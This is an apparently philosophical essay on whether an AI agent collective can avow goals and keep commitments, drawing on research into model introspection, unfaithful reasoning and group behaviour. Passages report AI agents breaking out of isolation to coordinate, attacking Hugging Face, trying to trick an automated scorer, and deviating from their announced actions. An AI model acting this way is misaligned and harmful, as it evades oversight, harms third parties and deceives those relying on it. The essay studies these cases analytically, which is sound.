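He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, found that agents can do much better if they send one another the right things. They wanted to know whether communication helps a group, or whether the group succeeds only because it uses more computation than one agent. So they compared each group with as many independent agents as the same number of tokens would pay for. The hardest standard for the group to beat was *pass@n*, the probability that at least one of n independent agents gets the answer right. If each agent has a probability p of answering a particular question correctly, then

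pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, if p is 0.1 and there are four agents, pass@n is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. No method of choosing among the four answers can be right more often than that, because all four are wrong about 66% of the time. A group that does better must have reached some of its answers through what its members told one another.

When the agents forwarded their private facts, their groups beat pass@n with models of three sizes, and by about a third with the 27-billion-parameter model. When every agent had all the information from the start, the existing group discussion methods that He and colleagues tested didn't even beat a majority vote among independent agents.

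This suggests that the flour-buying sub-agents should send the orchestrator plain facts, such as each mill's price and average reply time, as well as their conclusions. But the experiments divided written facts about the outside world among the agents. If the ranking sub-agent favours quick mills without having written anything about speed, it has nothing written to forward, and someone would have to notice the pattern in its choices before anyone could report it.

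### Groups that behave unlike their members

Even if every agent described itself fully, the group might not behave as those descriptions suggest. Better results alone don't show that this has happened, since the group may also have used more resources. Anthropic found that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. But its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for single agents. In a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. To account for resource use, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's performance by the best that a single agent could achieve with the same resources. A ratio above one would indicate that working together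 had helped.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how groups differ in what they prefer. Their agents played a game in which two randomly chosen players each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few encounters, and the rules don't reward agreement across the whole group. Running a language model for every move would have been too expensive, so the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, and simulated the games from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched games that the models actually played.

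The experiments used eleven pairs of words and four models, mostly in groups of 24, with 1,000 runs of each game. The groups usually settled on one word, but not always the one an agent preferred on its own. Sometimes interaction strengthened a preference the agents already had. Sometimes a group developed a clear preference although its members had started out neutral. In other cases the preference was reversed. An agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay" on its own, but groups of six or more such agents leaned towards "gay".

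The results also varied in ways that would be hard to predict from single agents. Single agents from all four models treated "her" and "his" almost alike, but in groups, two of the models converged on "her" and the other two on "his". When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of games that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew.

Every group in these simulations consisted of copies of one model. An agent could therefore have known which word it preferred, and that all the others preferred it too, and still have been wrong about which word the group would adopt. Choosing between two words is very different from buying flour, and these groups had no orchestrator. For orchestrated systems, the main evidence is Anthropic's observation that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the sub-agents behave.

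### What a language model can tell about itself

The orchestrator is also a language model, so it is hard to tell by asking whether it knows even its own aims. Language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can produce convincing descriptions of thoughts whether or not anything inside them matches those descriptions.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, dealt with this by changing a model's internal state and then asking the model about it. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a word such as "dust," subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" in this way,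 and he asked whether it noticed one.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

Another of his experiments tested whether a model treats words as its own. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activations at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended and explained why it had said it, even though Lindsey had put it there. Its answer evidently depended on its internal state as well as on the text.

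Later research has extended and challenged these results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the ability in models whose parameters are public. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, with no false alarms. When the researchers disabled part of the mechanism that makes the model refuse requests, it detected 63.8%, but it also gave false alarms in 7.3% of the control trials. Models seem to acquire the ability late in training, when developers teach them to prefer some answers over others. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

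It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could often tell that something was wrong but not what, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject, while the researchers left its activations alone. Two models that could detect real injections often mistook these prompts for injections. When the researchers also offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer, Llama 3.1 70B did little better than chance. The models may therefore be noticing only that something is unusual, without knowing whether the cause is in their activations or in the prompt.

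Other researchers have asked models about states they didn't insert. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four models from OpenAI and Google write a sentence and then judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The models nearly always said it was high if the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence and low if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and no better than random guessing.

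*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) made a similar comparison for grammar. It tested whether a model's answers about a sentence matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences more closely than one could predict from another model with nearly the same knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises the result as showing that any advantage models had in describing themselves came largely from similarity, so a similar model would have done about as well.

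*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes some evidence on the other side. Researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model made the better predictions, so it seems to have used something the records didn't contain. The paper calls the overall evidence mixed.

### Reasons that models leave out

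The mill might care more about why the collective chose one supplier over another than about the orchestrator's activations. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this written reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by giving a model a hint and checking whether its reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%.

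Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models with public parameters. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. He counted a hint as having influenced a model if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model.

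These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double the earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The omissions also occur when researchers don't plant hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes justified biased answers to ordinary questions without mentioning the bias.

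The difference between a model's reasoning and its final answer may matter more for a collective. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, and the answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't need to mention much. But if the ranking sub-agent wrote "this mill answers quickly, so I'll put it first" in its reasoning and then sent the orchestrator only the list of mills, the orchestrator would have no record of the reason.

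### Copies of the same model

Even if future models become excellent at introspection and the orchestrator always describes its own states correctly, it could still be wrong about the collective.

Lindsey counts a model's description of itself as introspective only if the state it describes influences the description internally, not through text the model has produced. A model that infers from its strange earlier answers that someone has manipulated it doesn't meet this criterion, since an outsider could read the same answers and infer the same thing. An orchestrator knows about its sub-agents only by reading what they send. It might notice at once if someone injected the thought of bread into its own activations, yet have no way of noticing the same injection in the sub-agent that ranks the mills. Its knowledge of the collective is at best like what the geography department's chair could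 have learned from the travel claims.

The problem remains even if every agent runs on the same model. The copies share trained parameters, but their activations depend on the text each one is processing. Similarly, if people type different figures into copies of the same spreadsheet, the formulas are identical, but nobody can read the total in one copy by looking at another.

A shared model could still help the orchestrator to *guess*. Someone might guess how her twin would react to an insult by imagining being insulted herself. Likewise, an orchestrator could consider what it would do with the ranking sub-agent's instructions and search results. The experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour gives this some support. But the orchestrator would need to know what the sub-agent had in its context, and the summary leaves most of that out. In the temperature experiment,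 models were no better at judging sentences written by a copy of themselves than different models were. And in the word game, even knowing each agent's preference perfectly wouldn't have been enough to predict the group's.

The collective's behaviour may also depend on something outside its agents. Suppose the software that connects the flour-buying agents drops every mill that hasn't answered within an hour, and the ranking sub-agent then sorts the remaining mills by price alone. Each agent could truthfully say that it was looking for the cheapest flour, yet the collective would favour mills that reply quickly. The agents couldn't discover this preference by introspection, because it comes from code that none of them has seen.

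Even an orchestrator that was very poor at introspection could describe the collective well if it had good records. Anthropic added detailed tracing to its system after users complained that agents were missing obvious information, and the traces let the engineers work out why. An orchestrator with a year of orders, prices and reply times could calculate that speed had mattered more than price, just as an accountant could.

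No researcher in these studies asked an orchestrator what its collective was trying to do and compared the answer with what the collective did. In the experiments on groups, the groups had to solve problems or agree on words, and in the experiments on self-description, researchers tested models one at a time. The results give reasons to doubt a sentence such as "our goal is to buy the cheapest flour", but they don't show how often such sentences are false.

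It wouldn't be hard to find out. One could adapt Young's method to the flour-buying collective:

1. Let the collective buy flour for a while, and ask the orchestrator what the collective's goal is.
2. Start again with an extra line in the ranking sub-agent's prompt that favours mills with quick replies, and don't tell the orchestrator.
3. Keep the runs in which the orders shift towards quick mills.
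4. Ask the orchestrator the same question, and count how often it mentions speed.

Some runs should include an irrelevant extra line instead, to check whether the orchestrator mentions speed anyway. One could then repeat the test with an orchestrator that can see all the orders and reply times. If it mentioned speed much more often, its earlier answers were probably wrong because it lacked information. If it kept saying that the goal was the cheapest flour however the orders changed, the mill would learn no more from its reply than from the manager's original request.

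## Whether an orchestrator's report is the collective's avowal

An orchestrator that kept saying "our goal is the cheapest flour" while the orders shifted towards quick mills would be a poor witness to the group's goal, but it might be speaking for the group rather than reporting on it. The bakery's board doesn't have to study the bakery before it says that the northern plant will close, because the staff act on what it says. An orchestrator that knew little about its sub-agents could speak for them in the same way, provided that they acted on its words.

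Whether an orchestrator's report is the collective's avowal depends on how the developers have connected the report to the rest of the system. They could build a flour-buying collective in at least five ways, all of which might give the same answer when a mill asks, "What are your goals?" That answer might determine what the sub-agents do later, only reflect what they do, or do neither.

### Setting goals and summarising results

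Suppose the orchestrator sets every goal. It decides that the collective will buy the cheapest flour that meets the standard, writes that goal into each sub-agent's instructions and rejects work that doesn't serve it. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes roughly this kind of orchestrator, which answers questions about public data. It calls specialised agents in turn, carries the user's original question and an improved version of it from stage to stage, and evaluates each agent's output.

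When such an orchestrator tells the mill its goal, the reply and its instructions to the sub-agents come from the same decision. If it rereads its replies when it plans the next order, a reply can settle something that nobody had decided. The mill might ask whether the collective would take flour from last year's harvest, which the manager never mentioned. If the orchestrator says no and then tells the ranking sub-agent to leave out last year's flour, its answer becomes the collective's policy, much as Pettit thinks a board's words become policy. But if a separate component answers the mill's letters and the orchestrator never sees the exchange, those answers don't settle what the collective will do.

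Even when the orchestrator's report settles something, the goal may belong to the orchestrator alone. Pettit concedes that a group that takes its voice from a dictator may be no more than an individual with helpers. These sub-agents exist only while the orchestrator has work for them, so they look even more like helpers than the bakery founder's staff did. We would have more reason to call the goal the collective's if a different model could take over as orchestrator, find the goal and the promises to the mill in the shared files, and carry on with them.

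Now suppose that the sub-agents decide for themselves what to look for, and the orchestrator only describes what they did. Its answer to the mill is then a report. If the next orders go to quick mills, it can fairly say that the summaries misled it. Pettit holds that a group's voice always avows the attitudes it ascribes to the group, but he means a voice that members follow. The sub-agents don't follow the orchestrator, so it is more like a journalist with unusually good access to the group.

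This can change without anyone intending it. Suppose three of last week's five orders happened to go to local mills, and the orchestrator wrongly concludes that "we prefer local mills". If that sentence stays in the text the orchestrator uses to write next week's instructions, the sub-agents may read that the team prefers local mills and start choosing them, which would make the mistaken report true.

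### Announcing the majority answer

In other systems, several agents answer the same question separately, and software announces the most common answer. If the N agents give the answers a₁ to a_N, the software picks the answer y that maximises

Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = y]

which is simply the number of agents who answered y.

This can work very well for questions that have a correct answer. If each of nine agents is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this "confabulation consensus" and attributes it to shared training, the wording of the prompt and the agents' influence on one another.

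Questions about goals raise a further difficulty, because an agent may not do what it says. Suppose the nine agents also vote on every order. Six say the goal is to buy the cheapest flour, so the software announces this. But in the votes on orders, seven choose whichever mill replied first. The software has counted correctly both times, but the announcement doesn't match the orders, just as the geography department's vote didn't match its travel claims.

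The announced goal can't settle how the agents vote next time, because nothing sends it back to them. It matches the orders only as well as the agents' descriptions of themselves do. If all nine agents are repeating a phrase from business letters, the software is a mouthpiece no matter how large the majority is.

### Keeping a record and working to it

Developers could also make the collective work to its own statements. A system of this kind might operate as follows:

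1. Before a statement about the collective's goals goes out, a checking agent compares it with a ledger of earlier statements.
2. If they conflict, the system either changes the new statement or withdraws the old one and tells the people who were relying on it.
3. It enters the result in the ledger.
4. It copies the relevant entries into every sub-agent's instructions.
5. It compares finished work with the ledger and sends back whatever doesn't fit.

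Suppose the ledger records that the collective buys the cheapest flour and that it will buy ten tonnes a week from Mill A until Christmas. In November, Mill B becomes cheaper. The checking agent finds the conflict, and the system has to decide which statement to change, as the bakery's directors had to after their straw vote. It might change the first, so that the collective buys the cheapest flour it can while keeping its existing promises.

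Parts of this design already exist. The orchestrator in *PublicAgent* retries after a temporary failure and returns to an earlier stage if a mismatch persists. However, it checks the results of data analysis rather than statements about its own goals.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how models handle promises in a simulated workplace with scripted colleagues. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised had released them. Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, dropped a promise if anybody told them to. When a bystander said that a cancelled promise was back in force, nearly all the models obeyed. It helped to give the models a rule about who may release a promise and a record of each promise's status, which an agent could maintain itself. Without that rule and record, Mill B might be able to end Mill A's weekly order just by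 writing that the order was off.

If the ledger works, a statement about the collective's goals settles what the sub-agents do, and the collective can't sensibly claim to have misread its own mind. Of the five designs, this one comes closest to making avowals in Pettit's sense. But the checking agent has to read the orders themselves. If it reads the sub-agents' summaries instead, the ranking sub-agent can go on favouring quick mills, and the ledger will show nothing wrong.

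### Twelve hundred agents without a spokesperson

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes how they organised themselves. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it warns are often unreliable, to read the very long transcripts, so its counts are rough.

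Nobody had authorised any agent to speak for the others. If an outsider had asked the board "What are your goals?", a good answer would have been that the agents wanted to learn how an automated scorer would judge them so they could trick it into passing them. METR's analysis found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour were interested in the scorer. But an agent that gave this answer would only have been reporting what it and many others were already trying to do.

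One agent came close to being a spokesperson. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Perhaps it acquired some authority this way, as Lackey's protester did.

But it wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack. The attack grew rapidly after other agents posted what they had discovered, and hundreds of agents left what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part. Yet only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's analysis gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. So the swarm changed direction even though no one had the authority to announce a new goal, somewhat as honeybees agree on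 a nest site.

On smaller matters, one agent's words could settle what another did. The agents took to posting "hold", "veto" and "go" to manage things they shared. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning that it would manipulate a person into giving access, and the first agent seems to have obeyed. But the agents had no settled procedure for vetoes. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

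They also had trouble knowing who was speaking. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature can show which agent wrote a message, but not whether the others had agreed to follow it. The agents on the board therefore had many small commitments to one another, but nobody who could make commitments for them all.

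### A test in two directions

The mill can't see how the developers built the collective, but an experimenter with access to the system could find out what its statements do. The following two-way test is this reference's own proposal:

- *Change the announcement.* Let the collective state its goal, and replace "cheapest" with "quickest" before any part of the system reads the sentence again. Leave everything else alone, and see whether later orders go to quick mills.
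- *Change the sub-agents.* Repeat the experiment with a hidden instruction to favour quick mills, and see whether the announced goal changes too.

In the first half, the experimenter should change only the sentence. Changing the manager's request instead might change both the announcement and the orders, but the request would explain both changes. The experimenter should also choose prices and reply times so that the cheapest mill is never the quickest.

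Suppose an experimenter runs each half 100 times on each design. For the swarm, she builds a harmless one made up of flour buyers. The swarm makes no announcement of its own, so she uses the statements of its busiest coordinator. The counts below are invented.

| Design | Announcement changed: orders follow it | Sub-agents changed: announcement follows them | Sub-agents changed: orders return to the announced goal |
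|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator sets every goal | 64 | 7 | 12 |
| Orchestrator only summarises | 6 | 71 | 3 |
| Software announces the majority answer | 5 | 38 | 4 |
| System works to a ledger | 91 | 9 | 78 |
| Swarm with no authorised speaker | 27 | 16 | 8 |

Suppose also that the orders shift to quick mills in about 5 runs out of 100 when she makes a trivial change in wording, such as replacing "cheapest" with "lowest-priced". The results for the summarising orchestrator and the majority answer would then give no evidence that their announcements settle anything. The summaries track the sub-agents fairly well, while the majority answer tracks them poorly.

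With these numbers, announcements usually determine the orders in both the system with a ledger and the one whose orchestrator sets every goal. The last column shows that when a hidden instruction drew the sub-agents away from the announced goal, the system with the ledger brought the orders back in 78 runs, and the other in only 12. A mill deciding whether to sell its lorries should care most about this column, because it shows what happens when the members stop following the announcement.

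The result for the swarm would mean that some buyers followed the coordinator but most didn't. It would be better to say which buyers followed it, and on which matters, than to force the whole swarm into one category.

A design could also score highly in both halves if, for example, its orchestrator gave instructions and also revised its statements when it noticed new habits among its sub-agents. That need not be a fault, since people also make up their minds about some things and discover others about themselves. But the mill would want to know which the orchestrator was doing when it wrote to them.

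The test is imprecise with 100 runs, since a count of 64 could easily come from a system that follows its announcements anywhere from 55% to 73% of the time. It could also mislead if the orchestrator noticed that it hadn't written the altered sentence and disowned it, as the model in Lindsey's experiment disowned the word "bread". Its own announcements might then determine the orders even though the altered ones didn't.

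### Whether sub-agents go along or are only parts

A high score would show that the sub-agents conform to the announcement, as a thermostat conforms to its setting. But for the announcement to be the collective's avowal, Pettit also requires the members to acquiesce in it.

Acquiescence is in some ways a weak requirement, since even an unwilling member acquiesces if he foresees what his work contributes to. A sub-agent told "We are buying flour for a bakery, so rank these mills by price" seems to have this information and to use it. If one mill quotes per sack and another per tonne, it may convert the prices without being told to, because it can work out what the buyers need.

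Some agents on the message board behaved more like reluctant employees. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent asked it to "please honor commit", and it appears to have decided to go ahead, although METR isn't sure that it did. A different agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it. If an agent can refuse for a reason like this, those that join in seem to be doing more than a cell does in a body.

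On the other side, Pettit thinks that people can't form a group agent through a device that works without their knowledge. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and this training could be such a device. A sub-agent may have no more discretion over whether to rank the mills than a scout bee has over whether to dance. What it writes about the team doesn't prove that it has discretion, because a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it. On this view, the collective is one organic agent that talks, rather than a group with a spokesperson.

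Parts can form an agent without acquiescing in it. In a simple learning system that Jørgensen and colleagues discuss, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither tries to maximise the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does. It would be odd to ask whether the actor acquiesces in forming that agent.

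I don't think the training settles the matter. A baker may have been raised to do what his employer tells him and still be a member of the bakery. But he might refuse to use the flour if he learned that it was stolen. We could test the ranking sub-agent by adding to its search results the information that the cheap flour is stolen. If it still ranked that flour first, it would be behaving like a part. If it objected, but only when it knew that the bakery would buy from the list, it would be connecting its work with what the group does, as a member has to.

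Acquiescence would then vary between systems, and even between sub-agents. Like the website visitors who pick out burnt loaves for the bakery, a sub-agent that receives a column of numbers to sort cannot know that it belongs to a collective. The agents on the message board knew that they were contributing to something larger, but they had no authorised voice to acquiesce in.

Even if the collective is a single organic agent, its statement may still be an avowal. A woman can avow an intention by saying "I'm coming" without her cells agreeing to it. She only needs to settle what she intends by saying so and give up the excuse of having misread her mind. The orchestrator would then be more like the part of her brain that produces speech than like a press officer, and it would make no sense to ask who had authorised it.

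### Whether such unstable systems can commit themselves

Whether the collective is a group or a single agent, it can commit itself on Monday only if something is still there on Friday to keep the commitment. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, warn against taking this for granted. They are writing about agents built around a single language model, and argue that four features of these models make such agents unstable:

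- *Statelessness.* A model keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next. Unless something puts Monday's promise back in front of it, it can't take the promise into account.
- *Randomness.* The same question can produce different answers.
- *Sensitivity to wording.* A mill that asks "What are you after?" instead of "What are your goals?" may get a different answer.
- *Dependence on language.* The model deals with the mills, the flour and its own role only through text, so an ambiguous or misleading description can change what it treats as its situation.

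Perrier and Bennett think that anything we call an agent should be identifiable, persist within and between sessions, and be reasonably consistent. They doubt that language-model agents reliably meet these conditions. Adding a memory helps but isn't enough, because the memory is only more text for the model to read, and the model's next output can still depart from it. Two agents can also share a model and part of a memory, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the other begins. On this view, the flour buyers' ledger might contain plenty of promises that no stable agent made.

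The best reply uses Perrier and Bennett's own comparison with corporations. They accept that a corporation, though it has no body, persists because of stable practices such as the law. The bakery could replace all its staff and still owe the bank for its ovens. A collective's commitments might likewise persist in its ledger and in the software that enforces it, even if the agents that read the ledger are replaced.

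Perrier and Bennett can answer that people run a corporation's practices, remember what they agreed and notice when a colleague misreads the minutes, whereas each agent that reads the ledger starts afresh. They also suspect that stability would make language models less versatile, because their versatility comes partly from the same variability that makes them unreliable. But the flour buyers need to be stable only about what they have promised. They can still be inventive in finding mills, just as a baker can invent new cakes while his employer keeps repaying its loan.

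We can also measure how stable a collective is, as Perrier and Bennett recommend for agents in general. Somebody could ask the flour buyers what their goal is, in twenty wordings on twenty days, and compare the answers with one another and with the orders.

The message board provides some later evidence of stability, though nobody designed it as a test. Many agents ran for days, and METR found that a name on the board usually referred to the same agent throughout. When one agent received another's notes, it continued the work. These agents may not have been typical, since some ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

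Agents also break their word for reasons that have little to do with instability. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six games in groups, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent formed a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. The same model always did what it had announced in some games and almost never did in others. Most deviations from the announcement were already in the agent's private plan, including more than 90% of those in the conditions with the most deception.

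An agent that forgets its announcement may be too unstable to commit itself. If an agent breaks its word because it planned to, it has kept to its plan, so it lacks honesty, not stability. The second case weakens the argument from instability but gives the mill little reason to trust the agent.

Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, which produced unequal gains from the first round. So if developers built the flour-buying collective from several companies' models, some sub-agents might treat the orchestrator's announcement as final while others ignored it.

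*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines other promises, which an agent already lacks the means to keep when it makes them. For instance, the flour buyers might promise to write as soon as they need more flour, although no part of the system runs until somebody sends it a message. To keep that promise, the collective would need a way to start itself up, which a better memory wouldn't provide.

The paper also refers to older research on software agents, which distinguished what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. An orchestrator that writes on Monday "We will order on Friday" is committing sub-agents that may not exist yet. It can reasonably do this only if the system will keep the instruction after Monday's conversation ends and pass it on to whichever sub-agents it creates on Friday.

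So language-model agents are probably stable enough to make some commitments, but many of the commitments they express may be worthless. Avowing was worthwhile for Ann even though she sometimes failed, and a collective with a good ledger might be as reliable as she was. But a ledger alone doesn't give the flour buyers something to lose, as Ann had.

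## Who is held to what an AI collective says

Suppose the flour-buying collective promises to buy ten tonnes a week from Mill A until Christmas, and the mill hires another miller to keep up. In mid-November the orders stop, though the bakery still needs flour and the mill can still deliver it, so there is no practical excuse for stopping. The mill still has to pay the new miller, and it wants to know whom it can hold to the promise.

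### Doubting a speaker and rebuking one

Pettit thinks people can respond in two ways when someone breaks her word without excuse. They can doubt her capacity, concluding that she can't live up to what she says, and stop relying on her. Or they can rebuke her, telling her that she could and should have kept her word. People who rebuke her assume she had the capacity all along. When a kitchen scale gives the wrong weight, we only doubt its capacity, because it makes no sense to tell a scale that it should have done better.

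On Pettit's account, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

1. The choice is significant, because the agent could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
2. The agent can judge the options, which takes both understanding and access to the relevant evidence.
3. The agent has enough control to act on its judgement.

Pettit argues that companies can meet all three. A bakery's board can ask whether it would be fair to leave a mill with an extra miller and no orders, and can then keep ordering.

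The flour-buying collective easily meets the first condition, since breaking the promise costs the mill money. The second is harder to meet, because although a language model can readily write that breaking promises is wrong, the orchestrator can't judge the decision to drop Mill A if the sub-agent that places the orders never reported it. Whether the collective meets the third depends on how the developers built it. If it checks its orders against a ledger of promises, it could start ordering from the mill again, but an orchestrator that only summarises could agree with the mill's whole complaint without changing the orders.

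A rebuke must also have a lasting effect on the group. The orchestrator might apologise fluently to the mill, then lose the exchange when its next session begins. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit suggest that people may sometimes hold a group responsible before it is fully fit to be held responsible, because doing so encourages it to become so, much as parents do with children. That could work on the flour buyers if the system stored complaints and changed its behaviour in response. But if an engineer has to read the complaint and rewrite the prompts, the mill has really addressed the engineer rather than the group.

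### A chatbot's advice about refunds

In a small case, a Canadian tribunal dealt with a false statement by a single AI system. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. A chatbot there said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers couldn't claim after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction in time, but Air Canada refused. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

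In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found for Moffatt. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, and thought Air Canada was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the site's pages.

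So the airline doubted the chatbot, which it planned to repair, and the tribunal held the airline responsible. Neither of them rebuked the chatbot.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that his reliance had caused him a loss. Rivers accepted all five points and noted that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

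Under the decision, the chatbot's answer was a misreport of the airline's existing policy, not a new policy. The chatbot was like the press officer who announced the wrong month for the closure of the bakery's northern plant. The damages of $650.88 were exactly the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, which is the same amount that a binding promise would have brought. (Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.) The distinction between a misreport and a promise would have mattered if Air Canada had taken reasonable care over its chatbot. It could then have defeated a claim for negligence, whereas a company must normally keep a promise however careful it has been.

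Lawyers have discussed the case widely, but it carries limited weight. It was a small claim that the tribunal decided without an oral hearing, and neither side had a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program.

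### A chatbot that promised to pay

A Chinese court has since considered a chatbot that made something closer to a pledge. In June 2025, according to Sixth Tone, a man called Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

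The court dismissed his claim in January 2026, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the judgment is final. The court disregarded the promise for two reasons. First, an AI has no capacity for civil rights and so "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent", as City News Service quotes the judgment. Second, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the developer hadn't authorised the system to make binding promises. The court also found that Liang hadn't shown any real harm, and held that users who sue over false answers of this kind must prove that the developer was at fault.

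Two other rulings went against the companies. An AI-generated summary, the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), reports that a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's publicly accessible false claim that a German association received government money. Another AI-generated summary, the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), reports that a court held Baidu liable for defamation after its AI answers falsely stated that a lawyer had gone to prison.

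The judges did not make the AI system pay in any of these four cases. They differed over whether the company or the person who believed the system should bear the loss, and the facts explain much of the difference. Moffatt spent money because of what an airline's chatbot said about that airline's own fares. Liang couldn't show that he had lost anything, and he had little reason to think the developer had agreed to pay the large sum its chatbot offered him, a stranger, to settle an argument.

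### Speaking for a firm and speaking for itself

Air Canada's chatbot spoke for a firm that had a policy on refunds and money to pay for mistakes. Anyone who disputes what such a chatbot says can ask the usual questions about proxy speech, such as whether the firm authorised it to deal with the subject, without needing to ask whether the chatbot has beliefs or could be held responsible.

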